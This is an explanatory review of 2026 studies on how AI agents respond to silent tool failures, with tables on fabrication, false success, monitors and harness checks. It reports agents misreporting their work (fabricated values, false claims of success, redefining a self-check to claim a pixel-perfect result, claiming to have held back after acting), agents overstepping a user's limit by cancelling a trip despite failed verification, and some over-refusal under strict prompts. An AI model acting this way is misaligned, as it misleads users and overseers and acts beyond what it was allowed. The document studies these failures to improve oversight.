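*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how agents respond to tool failures with and without an error message. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems, including share trading, travel booking and file management. In most trials, one tool call failed in one of four ways. Three produced an error message: the call timed out, the tool was no longer available, or one of its parameters had a new name. In the fourth, the tool returned a plausible wrong value without an error message, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Later calls worked normally.

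A separate language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its input included the call, the result and the agent's next message, but not whether a fault had occurred. The analysis included 1,694 of the 1,920 trials. In the rest, the fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

| Result of the tool call | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
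|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Tool no longer available | 273 | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Successful call, no fault | 306 | 26.8% |

Overall, agents reacted to 91.3% of the explicit errors. The rate for wrong values is less certain, with a 95% interval from 46% to 71%, because there were only 24 tasks.

The last row of the table matters because an agent that reports problems with 26.8% of good results will also flag some wrong values by chance. If those reports are equally likely whether or not the value is wrong, the share of wrong values the agent really noticed, among those it wouldn't have flagged anyway, is

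$$\frac{0.588 - 0.268}{1 - 0.268} \approx 0.44.$$

The same calculation gives 0.88 for explicit errors.

The baseline also shows how many false alarms to expect if the agent asks for help whenever it treats a result as a problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 apparently successful results are wrong. The agent would ask for help with 29 of the wrong results and about 255 of the 950 correct ones, which is nearly nine false alarms for each failure caught. With the costs in the refund example, it should accept at most four false alarms per failure caught.

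Some of the baseline reports may have been justified, because the simulated systems produced errors of their own, such as failed logins. The baseline excludes trials where the judged call returned such an error, but an agent may still have been discussing an error from an earlier call.

Wrong values had little effect on the final state of the simulated systems. After a wrong value, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. However, this measure only covers what the agent changed. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and repeats it to the user, the state of the system is still correct.

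### Do reasoning models notice more?

Kraishan tested six models in three pairs, each matching a model that reasons at length before answering with one that doesn't: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. On matched trials, the reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the non-reasoning models. They were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action, but recovered about as often.

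Kraishan suggests that reasoning helps a model more with finding another action than with checking a returned value. Alternatively, a reasoning model may notice the fault but not mention it in its message, which the judge would count as a miss. The effect on deference is similar, because a person who reads only the messages won't learn that anything went wrong. The evidence covers only three pairs, and the difference in noticing was clear only for Qwen3.

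Kraishan also tested the two Claude models with an added line in the prompt that told the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. The line made almost no difference. The agents treated 60.6% of wrong values as a problem without it and 59.6% with it.

### How incomplete data becomes a wrong answer

If an agent misses a tool failure, it may give the user a wrong answer or claim to have finished a task that it hasn't. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studied the answers that agents gave after tool failures, using real files, databases and a local web server. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 made 2,100 attempts at 30 tasks, each with a planned fault in one tool. An attempt counted as *fabrication* if the final answer stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as *honest failure*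 if the agent gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable.

Across all nine fault types, 45.6% of runs were correct, 17.3% were fabrications and 37.1% were honest failures. The table shows five of these types.

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data, no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
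| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

When the operating system denied agents permission to read a file, they rarely completed the task but usually admitted that they had failed. When they received partial data, they answered correctly far more often but also fabricated far more often. One agent received half of the rows in a sales file, added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750.

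The fabrication rate for partial data is probably an underestimate, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. For example, some queries returned only one row, so there was nothing to leave out.

Kaynar and colleagues found that when a fault persisted, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. One might expect the reverse, since agents that keep retrying may run out of steps. The difference doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication, because an agent has a reason to retry only if it has seen that something is wrong. When the data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

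The researchers call this *silent ingestion*, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it and bases its answer on it. To test whether the data was responsible, they kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it rules out the possibility that partial data led to more fabrication only because it occurred in harder tasks. The size of the effect varied between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and never with a denial, while the figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 37% and 33%.

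When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without first writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial data. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's result for reasoning models. However, Kraishan compared models with different amounts of reasoning instead of removing the reasoning from the same models, and the models without extended thinking could still explain their steps.

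### Checking the answer against the tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to catch fabricated answers. In an early version, a language model judged whether each answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model had no way to verify the answers, so its rejections did little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

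The final version relies mostly on code. Before the agent submits an answer, the monitor goes through these checks:

1. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
2. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, the monitor recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved.
3. For other values, the monitor searches the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of its main values appears there.
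4. If the answer passes, a language model checks only whether it addresses the question the user asked.

After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily spoil a correct answer. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also monitors the run after an error appears and can suggest a different approach.

With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth check, fabrication fell only to 13.4% and correct answers rose only to 54.7%. The language model was therefore useful when given a narrower question, although it had performed poorly at judging fabrication.

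With the monitor, fabrication on partial data fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In most of these runs, the monitor never intervened during the work because no error message activated it. Its final check can't help much either. If the agent correctly adds up half of the rows, the monitor adds up the same half and gets the same total. To catch the mistake, it would need information from outside the partial data, such as a separate count of how many rows the file should contain.

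A monitor can also inspect each tool result as it arrives. IBM's *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model whether the result accomplishes what the user asked. This check is meant for cases such as a web service that returns the success code 200 with the text "Service under maintenance". In IBM's own test on database questions, the check nearly doubled one measure of how many queries the agent at least partly accomplished. However, a missing row is harder to recognise from the result's text than a maintenance message.

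### When does an extra instruction help?

Kraishan's instruction to check results had no effect, but a different instruction nearly eliminated fabrication in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked a model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in most tests) for values it could get only from a tool, such as a bank balance or a patient's test result, and the tool always returned something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value the tool hadn't supplied, passed on an unusable one without a warning, or gave a false reason for refusing, such as having no access to balances.

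With a typical prompt for a deployed agent, 14.1% of answers were dishonest. The rate was 0% when the tool returned the status "error". When the status was "ok", the rate was 45.3% if the tool returned the placeholder "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, 23.3% if it returned corrupted text, and 3.5% if the response broke off before the value.

The researchers then told the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and listed what counts as a failure, including empty results, redacted values and unreadable text. The rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. When they asked the model to verify the result but gave it no way to declare failure, the rate fell only to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. None of the nine agent-building frameworks they examined included instructions for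 handling tool failures in its default prompt.

This is a large improvement for one short instruction, but the test didn't measure how often the model would reject good data. Every result was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. Developers would need to test the line on working tools before using it as a trigger for asking for help.

Kaynar and colleagues tried a third instruction, which told agents to say when data was unavailable and never to state a value that hadn't come from a tool. The table compares the results of all three instructions.

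| Instruction | What the tool returned | Outcome measured | Without / with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each result | Plausible wrong value | Agent treats it as a problem | 60.6% / 59.6% |
| Don't make up values | Permission denied | Fabrication | 15% / 6% |
| Don't make up values | Partial data | Fabrication | 38% / 40% |
| Write "OK" or "FAILED" | Visibly unusable result or error | Dishonest answer | 14.1% / 0.87% |

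The results probably differ because the agent could see some faults in the tool's output but not others. The two middle rows of the table are the best evidence for this, because they use the same models and instruction and differ only in the fault. An instruction can change how an agent handles a problem it can see, but it doesn't provide the missing rows or the true price, so an agent that compares a plausible wrong value with its expectations may find nothing wrong.

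The gap between 6.5% and 0.87% shows that the wording also matters. The tasks differed too, since Kraishan's agents had to notice the fault in the middle of a longer task and Sethi's model only had to answer one question. None of the three studies tested the status line on plausible wrong values. If the explanation above is right, the agent would usually write "OK" for these values.

### Silent failures in scientific tools

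The researchers in these experiments created the faults themselves. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined existing tools instead. It covered 15 biology and medicine databases that agents can use through a platform called ToolUniverse, and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases.

The audit shows that silent failures occur in real tools without anyone injecting them, but its 46% figure doesn't measure how often an agent would meet one in ordinary work. The team chose the 15 databases partly because they had suspected faults, and it wrote test cases specifically to reproduce the suspected faults it found in documentation and bug reports.

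Most of the failures began before the agent saw the result. In 52 cases, the fault was in the database's programming interface, which often offered less than its website. In another 25, it was in the *wrapper*, the software that connects the interface to the agent. A few examples show what can go missing:

- A search of EMDB, an archive of molecular structures with more than 61,000 entries, returns at most 1,000 results. An agent may present them as the complete list.
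- The wrapper for a database of microbial genomes leaves out the quality scores, so the agent can't tell a good genome from a contaminated one.
- For some clinical trials, the tool reports success with an empty list of outcomes. The website states that nobody has posted results yet, but the agent doesn't receive that statement.

The agent can also misread data that arrives intact. ChIP-Atlas, a database about how proteins bind to DNA, gives scores as $-10\log_{10}(q)$, where a smaller $q$ means stronger statistical evidence. A score of 500 means $q = 10^{-50}$, but the agent read the score as a raw count. Singh and colleagues also observed that the agent usually reported visible errors, such as an unavailable service, but often failed to mention that results might be incomplete.

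### Do agents read the label or the content?

These results suggest that agents respond more to an error label than to the content of a result. In Kraishan's tests, agents noticed timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters about equally often, although each requires a different response. In the study by Sethi and colleagues, the status "error" was enough to prevent dishonest answers, but when the status was "ok", the same model often reported "[REDACTED]" as if it were a value.

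Agents pay some attention to the content of a tool's response. They treated wrong values as a problem about twice as often as good ones, and they seem to notice obvious gaps more easily. A response that broke off before the requested value rarely led to a dishonest answer, but a file with half its rows missing often led to fabrication, perhaps because the remaining rows looked like a complete file. Sethi and colleagues propose having software turn unusable results into explicit errors before the model sees them. They haven't tested this, and it would only work for faults the software can detect.

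Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. Kaynar and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, only to grade answers. In their tests, a more capable agent didn't necessarily fabricate less. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% vs. 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often (19.0% vs. 5.5%). Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

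*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on a stronger model. It tested agents on retail tasks with some faulty tools. Some of these tools returned a wrong value without an error, such as a refund status of "tuna". After calling such a tool, GPT-5.4 used the wrong value in a later call in 55.9% of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 75.5%. None of the four models analysed did this when the tool returned an explicit error, though an error message contains no value to use.

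GPT-5.4 often recognised that it was stuck. It ended 80.6% of its failed runs with faulty tools by reporting that it couldn't find or verify the answer, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a wrong value in 65.9% of its failed runs. Such a report could trigger a handover, but it may come only after the agent has used the wrong value in several other calls. Some handovers would also be unnecessary, because the tasks were still solvable.

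Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested two models on tasks with faults that the agent could work around. GPT-5.4 completed 45.3% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 41.0%. The benchmark only scores the final result, so it doesn't show how often the agents missed the fault and how often they noticed it but couldn't recover.

None of these studies shows how often the strongest current models notice a plausible wrong value. They may be better at spotting contradictions, such as a price of 58 when an earlier invoice was for 85. But if the agent has seen nothing that contradicts the 58, then even with perfect reasoning it couldn't tell that the price is wrong without consulting another source.

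## Why do agents claim success when the state shows failure?

An agent's final message may be wrong even when the agent could have checked its work. For example, the refund agent may write that the money is on its way when the payments table contains no refund. Researchers call it *false success* when an agent claims that a task is done but the state of the environment shows otherwise. Because the case looks closed, no colleague takes it over, and the customer may not notice for days.

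### Comparing the final state with the closing message

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark where agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The benchmark counts a run as failed if its final state doesn't match the one the task required, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani searched the closing message of each failed run for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, were labeled ambiguous. A person reviewed 200 of the labels and found 91.5% correct.

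| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. Since most runs succeeded, false successes were about 10% of all airline and retail runs. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 12% of the claims in those two domains were false. A claim would then raise the estimated chance of success from 78% to 88%. That is above the refund example's 80% threshold, but far below the 98% that the cost rule requires when an error costs ten times as much.

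The share of failures that agents falsely reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. Qwen tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani also found false success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs on AppWorld, where agents use simulated personal apps and record "success" or "fail" at the end. This figure is mainly of historical interest because the agents used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. It also excludes two agent designs that never recorded a failure.

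Newer models still make false claims. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra controlled robot arms and claimed completion in 71% to 82% of their failed attempts. A separate judge that saw only the final camera images recognised 70% to 81% of these false claims, so the failure was often visible. Physical tasks are very different from customer service, so these rates don't show that agents have become worse.

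False claims also occur in ordinary software work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69% overstated success. One agent said its change would ensure that a database's tables existed, but its code discarded every command because each one began with a comment. The user discovered this after restarting the server. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with a disputed claim.

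### Does it help if the customer can check?

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the state. In telecom, the simulated customer can also change it and check the result. If the agent wrongly says the phone works again, the customer can try it and reply that it doesn't. The agent then has to keep working or admit failure, which would explain why only 3% of telecom failures ended in a false claim.

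Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because only one domain was of this kind, and it produced only 15 false successes. Telecom also differs in that its tasks involve troubleshooting devices and agents completed 89% of them, compared with 78% in the other two domains, so its failures may be of a different kind. The phrase search could miss some telecom claims, but even if every ambiguous message were a false claim, the rate would rise only to 21%. A better test would run the same airline tasks twice, once with customers who can look up their bookings and once with customers who can't.

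### When the agent has checked its own work

Some agents make false claims even after checking their work. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which tested models with different harnesses, 35 of 45 failed runs ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. The harnesses didn't show agents the grader's test, so each agent had to devise its own.

One agent had to make a hardware design produce the right images, and it compared the design's output with images from its own model of the design. When a difference remained, the agent changed which frames it compared instead of fixing it. This brought the difference to zero, and the agent reported that the output was pixel-perfect. In three other reports, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed it on something outside its work, and the grader later failed the work on those same points. A check that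 the agent can redefine is therefore weak evidence of success, even if the agent did run it.

A check's result can also become outdated moments after the agent runs it. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a task in which agents had to repair a database while a hidden process restored the fault about once per second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent made a test entry that succeeded just before the fault returned, then reported that it had fixed the fault. In the normal version of the task, all 17 agents repaired the database and reported it correctly. The result suggests repeating a check after a delay when something else could undo the repair, although few real faults return every second.

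### Why model judges missed false success

A developer who can't query the state might ask another model to read the run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on runs that had ended in real or false success. Among the prompts, one used a checklist, one asked for a step-by-step review, and one left out the closing message. No judge scored above 0.65 AUROC, and most results were below 0.58.

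According to Advani, the judges took confident language as evidence of completion. Three judges rated completion on a scale from 0 to 1, and they scored runs with wording such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the real outcome. But confident language can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised Claude's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64. Giving Claude the list of required actions raised it only to 0.63.

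Advani also reports that judges did badly on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54. The result is weak evidence of how well they detect failure. Every run in the test had failed, so a perfect judge would have rejected them all and scored 0.5.

A more recent judge did much better on a related task. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a coding agent's report with the record of its work. On 419 reports, its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93%, compared with about 80% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The improvement over Advani's judges may come from the newer model, but the task was also easier because a judge can look for a test run in a log, while a customer-service transcript may not show the final state of the database.

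### Simple detectors and their labels

Advani also trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs that appear in a run. Their AUROC was about 0.83 on new tasks from domains they had seen in training. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to between 0.79 and 0.83, while a more complex one got worse.

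The labels come from comparing past runs with the correct final state. A shop therefore needs an external check, or a person who can make the same comparison, for at least some runs before it can train the classifier.

The table applies Advani's results to 1,000 runs with 70 false successes and 930 real ones. It uses the refund costs, where each caught failure saves 8 and each false alarm wastes 2.

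| Runs flagged | False successes caught | False alarms | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 14 | 260 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| 200 | 62 | 138 | 220 |

Of these three options, flagging 100 runs saves the most. The next 100 flags would catch only 12 more false successes and add 88 false alarms. The classifier reads each run after it has ended, so the saving also assumes that the reviewer can still undo the error.

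According to Advani, the classifier caught 72% of false successes when it flagged 10% of runs, while the best judge caught 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference. The published figures imply that about 45% of the judge's test runs were false successes, compared with 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could have caught only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so it gives a fairer comparison: 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge.

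### Reading the state before the final report

The telecom result can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of the task. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) avoided this problem by changing only the interface between the agent and its tools. Each pair of runs used the same model, task and fault. The tool's response might report success when the required state didn't hold, or failure when it did. The agent could verify the state before its final report in only one of the two runs.

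Across 144 pairs, verification reduced the rate of incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points (95% interval 18.1 to 37.5), or 40 fewer incorrect claims. The rate fell by 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus. It did not change for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also received the verification results but already reported cautiously enough to avoid the incorrect claims without them. In a smaller test of 27 pairs, where the response exaggerated how much of a task was complete, verification reduced the rate by 51.9 points.

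This is better evidence that reading the state prevents false claims than the telecom result is. Wang created the faults deliberately, so we don't know how much verification would help in ordinary use. If such faults affected 2% of tasks and verification helped as much as it did in Wang's experiment, it would prevent about six false claims per 1,000 tasks.

Even a cautious model may benefit from a check. An agent that writes "I can't confirm the refund" avoids a false claim, but someone still has to find out whether the customer received the money. If the agent can query the payments table, it may be able to settle the case without handing it to a person.

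### Refusing after the action

Even an accurate final report can come too late. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled the flight first, then found no suitable replacement. They accurately told the traveller that the rebooking had failed, but by then the traveller no longer had a flight.

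As with the refund payment, the trigger has to come before the action. The agent should look for a seat, reserve it if possible, and only then cancel the old booking. If there is no seat, it can ask the traveller while the original flight is still available.

Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments to measure whether agents stop in time. The tasks in a pair are the same except for one change to the request, the tools or the data. The agent should complete the original task, but in the changed version it should refuse or ask a question, for example because an important detail is missing or two records conflict. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

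This design gives no credit for indiscriminate caution. An agent that always acts scores zero, and so does one that always refuses. If an agent ignores the content and acts with probability $a$, its expected score is at most

$$a(1-a) \leq 0.25.$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%. Gemini did better on the original tasks (90.5% correct, compared with 76.5% for Claude), while Claude did better on the changed ones (79.0%, compared with 65.4%). Assuming every error on an original task was a needless question, Claude would be cheaper under the refund costs only if more than about a fifth of tasks called for stopping.

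Across all models, agents stopped and explained why in 59.9% of runs on the changed tasks. In 17.8%, they held back from the action but didn't say anything was wrong, so nobody would know to step in. In 19.7%, they went ahead without objecting. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, the agent mostly took the action and then claimed to have held back. Liu and colleagues call this *post-hoc abstention*. It was more common in some models. GPT-5.1 did it in 10.1% of its runs on changed tasks that involved altering the environment.

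Agents were no more careful in tasks where an action would change something. They correctly stopped in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that were only requests for information. Under the cost rule, agents should be more careful in tasks that change something wherever errors are harder to undo.

Few of the failures happened because the evidence came too late. In one of the benchmark's flight tasks, seven models cancelled the booking before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, although the contradiction was in the request from the start. Liu and colleagues also examined tasks where the agent could discover the problem only by using a tool. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had seen the evidence and continued anyway. In 23% it never found the evidence, and in 3% it acted before the evidence was available.

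A stricter prompt changed how often agents stopped, but it didn't help every model. The prompt instructed three models to verify the request before acting and to refuse or ask if anything was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 40.1% to 62.9%. Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it refused or asked questions on 40.7% of the original tasks, up from 18.8%.

A trigger can also arrive in time but fail to stop the agent. In one task, the user told the agent not to cancel a trip unless a verification tool confirmed the traveller, and the researchers made that tool return an error. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 refused to cancel. Claude Opus 4.7 looked up the traveller's account instead and cancelled on that basis. GPT-5.5 called the verification tool five times, got an error each time, and cancelled the trip anyway.

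## Who should act on a failed check, the model or the harness?

An agent can have the evidence it needs and still act against it. GPT-5.5 cancelled the trip after five failed verification calls, though the harness could have blocked the cancellation. Dip and colleagues, who found exact checks for 61 of 84 operations, also tested whether the model or the harness should decide what to do. Some of their agents received evidence of a fault, some also had permission to give no answer, and some worked in a harness that withheld the faulty result, as their proposed system, SilentGuard, does.

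### The count identity

Suppose an agent searches a catalogue for the number of records that meet conditions A and B. If 150 records meet A and 40 of those also meet B, a working interface returns 40. But if the documentation gives the wrong name for the second filter, the interface may ignore that filter and return 150 with a success code.

The agent can't detect the fault from that response, because the format is right and 150 is a plausible number of records. The interface returns only the total, so the agent can't look for records that don't meet B. It has to run further queries to find the fault.

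SilentGuard therefore asks for the number of records that meet A, and the number that meet A but not B. If the interface works, the counts must add up:

$$N(A \land B) + N(A \land \lnot B) = N(A), \qquad 40 + 110 = 150.$$

An interface that ignores B returns 150 for all three queries. Two of the counts should add up to the third, but 150 + 150 is 300. This mismatch proves that the interface didn't answer at least one query as sent, and the harness can detect it without having the right count. Software testers call this kind of identity a metamorphic relation. SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition in the request, since the interface could ignore any of them. With three conditions, this takes six extra queries and no extra model calls.

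### Evidence, permission and enforcement

In the main test, seven open-weight models answered 36 questions about a synthetic catalogue of 400 records, with and without injected faults. The six kinds of fault included ignoring a filter, treating "and" as "or", and capping the total at five. Each fault repeated on every call, so resending a query returned the same wrong number.

| Setup | Wrong answers with a fault (range across models) | Correct answers without a fault |
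|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% (32–87%) | 84.9% |
| Warning after a failed check | 70.1% (19–87%) | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% (0–59%) | 83.5% |
| Harness withholds the count | 1.7% (0–4%) | 84.9% |

The warning alone barely helped, although the agents noticed it. With an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence averaged 1.00 on fault-free runs and 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The agents still reported the flagged count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. A harness that asked for help whenever stated confidence was below 0.8 might have caught many of these answers.

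Permission to abstain, a short instruction that let the agent say it couldn't determine the count, made the warning much more effective, though the size of the effect varied by model. Without a check, the same instruction left 73.3% of answers wrong, because the agents had no particular reason to doubt the number.

Dip and colleagues then used one model, gpt-oss-120b, as a judge in four settings. The table shows the share of wrong answers when there was a fault.

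| What the judge saw | Judge advised the agent | Harness blocked what the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Request and response only | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Extra queries as well | 71.2% | 6.1% |

With the extra queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the runs that had a fault. When it could only advise, the agents still reported the count in 77.4% of flagged runs. Blocking without the extra queries didn't help either, because the judge couldn't tell which counts were wrong. This is the most convincing comparison in the study, since only the judge's evidence and authority changed.

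The way the harness blocks a result also matters. SilentGuard repeats a failed request once. If the count fails again, SilentGuard removes the number from the response and then accepts only an answer based on a count that passed. After two rejected answers, it replies that the count cannot be determined. In a version that left the failed number visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. For about half of those wrong answers, the agent had kept rewriting its query until one passed, then reported that query's count.

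### Do stronger models need enforcement?

Three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, gave wrong answers in 70.2% of faulty runs without a check and in 0.5% when the harness withheld the count. Sol had the highest rate of all ten models without a check, 89.4%, but it responded best to warnings. Its rate fell to 11.3% with a warning and to 2.3% with both a warning and permission to abstain. With both, Terra was still wrong in 35.9% of runs and Luna in 45.1%.

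Warnings also made these models less useful when nothing was wrong. The models answered 92.1% of the fault-free questions correctly without a check, 71.8% with the warning system and 98.1% with SilentGuard. When the models were told to run the count check themselves, only 4.5% of answers to faulty questions were wrong, but correct answers to fault-free questions fell to 20.4%, probably because the models mostly refused to answer.

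A developer could therefore rely on warnings for some models, but would have to test each one. The three newer models all come from one vendor, and the evidence on them is harder to check because the researchers can't release logs from the company's internal platform where the models ran.

### Real interfaces and faults that pass the check

The low error rates above apply to faults that the count identity can usually detect. Outside the benchmark, Dip and colleagues sent misnamed filters to 15 public research interfaces. Ten ignored at least one and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned 2,921,148 when the correct count was 4,225.

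Agents then worked with nine of these interfaces, using documentation with one wrong filter name. The seven open models gave wrong answers in 89.8% of runs without a check and 21.3% with SilentGuard, while correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. A simpler check, which compares each filter name with the interface's published list, did just as well alone (21.0% wrong), so the count identity wasn't responsible for the improvement. The simpler check rejects a request with an unlisted name before it runs and returns an error, so the agent can correct the name. This supports the proposal by Sethi and colleagues to turn silent faults into explicit errors where software can detect them.

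Most of the remaining errors occurred on interfaces where filters go inside a longer search text, which the name check can't parse. The name check also didn't help when the documentation gave a valid filter but the wrong date format. For that case, SilentGuard has a second check that changes the filter's value and tests whether the count changes. This second check reduced wrong answers from 97.1% to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct.

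Some faults leave the count identity intact. Suppose a search for "batch_1" also matches "batch_10", which adds 15 records to the 40 correct ones. The interface returns 55, and the opposite query returns 95. The two counts still add up to the total of 150, so the wrong count passes. Dip and colleagues wrote six new fault types after they had finished the method and tested the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining ones came from faults the identity couldn't detect.

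### Abstaining, repairing and retrying

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. In the main test's runs with faults, it lowered the share of correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%, and 95.8% of runs ended without a count. Dip and colleagues reply that an interface with a persistent fault can't supply the right number, so the agent can only report a wrong one or say that it doesn't have the answer.

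When a failed check triggers a request for help, abstaining is useful if somebody takes over the task. The researchers estimated results for a mix of tasks in which one in four has a fault. Without a check, agents answered 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers were wrong. With SilentGuard, they answered 67%, and 3.3% were wrong. If a person resolves every unanswered task and the costs are the same as in the refund example, 100 tasks would cost about 241 without a check and 88 with SilentGuard. Asking about every task would cost 200. The benefit would be smaller if faults were rarer.

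The harness could instead try to repair the count by calculating it another way. On the faults the researchers designed this repair for, 57.3% of answers were correct and 3.0% were wrong. On 216 tasks with the new fault types, repair gave 79 correct answers and 102 wrong ones, while SilentGuard gave 41 correct and 53 wrong. Of the 102 wrong answers, 49 were marked "verified". A false "verified" label is especially harmful when the agent is meant to defer to a person, because it gives that person a reason not to check the answer.

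Retrying works better when a fault soon disappears. On ToolMaze, a benchmark from other researchers, agents completed 60.4% of tasks with a one-time fault when the harness sent every call twice, compared with 47.6% with SilentGuard. But this also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 times with SilentGuard.

### Should an uncertain check block the agent?

If a check can block a response, its false alarms will stop good work. Dip and colleagues had this problem with *learned checks*, patterns that held in past correct responses, such as one date always coming before another. An unusual but correct response can break such a pattern.

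Their solution is to block on exact checks and only warn on uncertain ones. If a learned check held in all $n$ correct examples, they estimate its false-alarm rate as

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

The harness withholds a result if this estimated rate is at most 1%. An estimate that low requires at least 98 examples, except for exact checks, where the researchers set the rate to zero. On ToolMaze, no learned check had more than 52 examples, so the harness only issued a warning when one failed. On 80 tasks, agents succeeded in 33.5% of runs with warnings and 32.1% of runs in which the harness withheld the data. That difference is too small to show that the rule is right.

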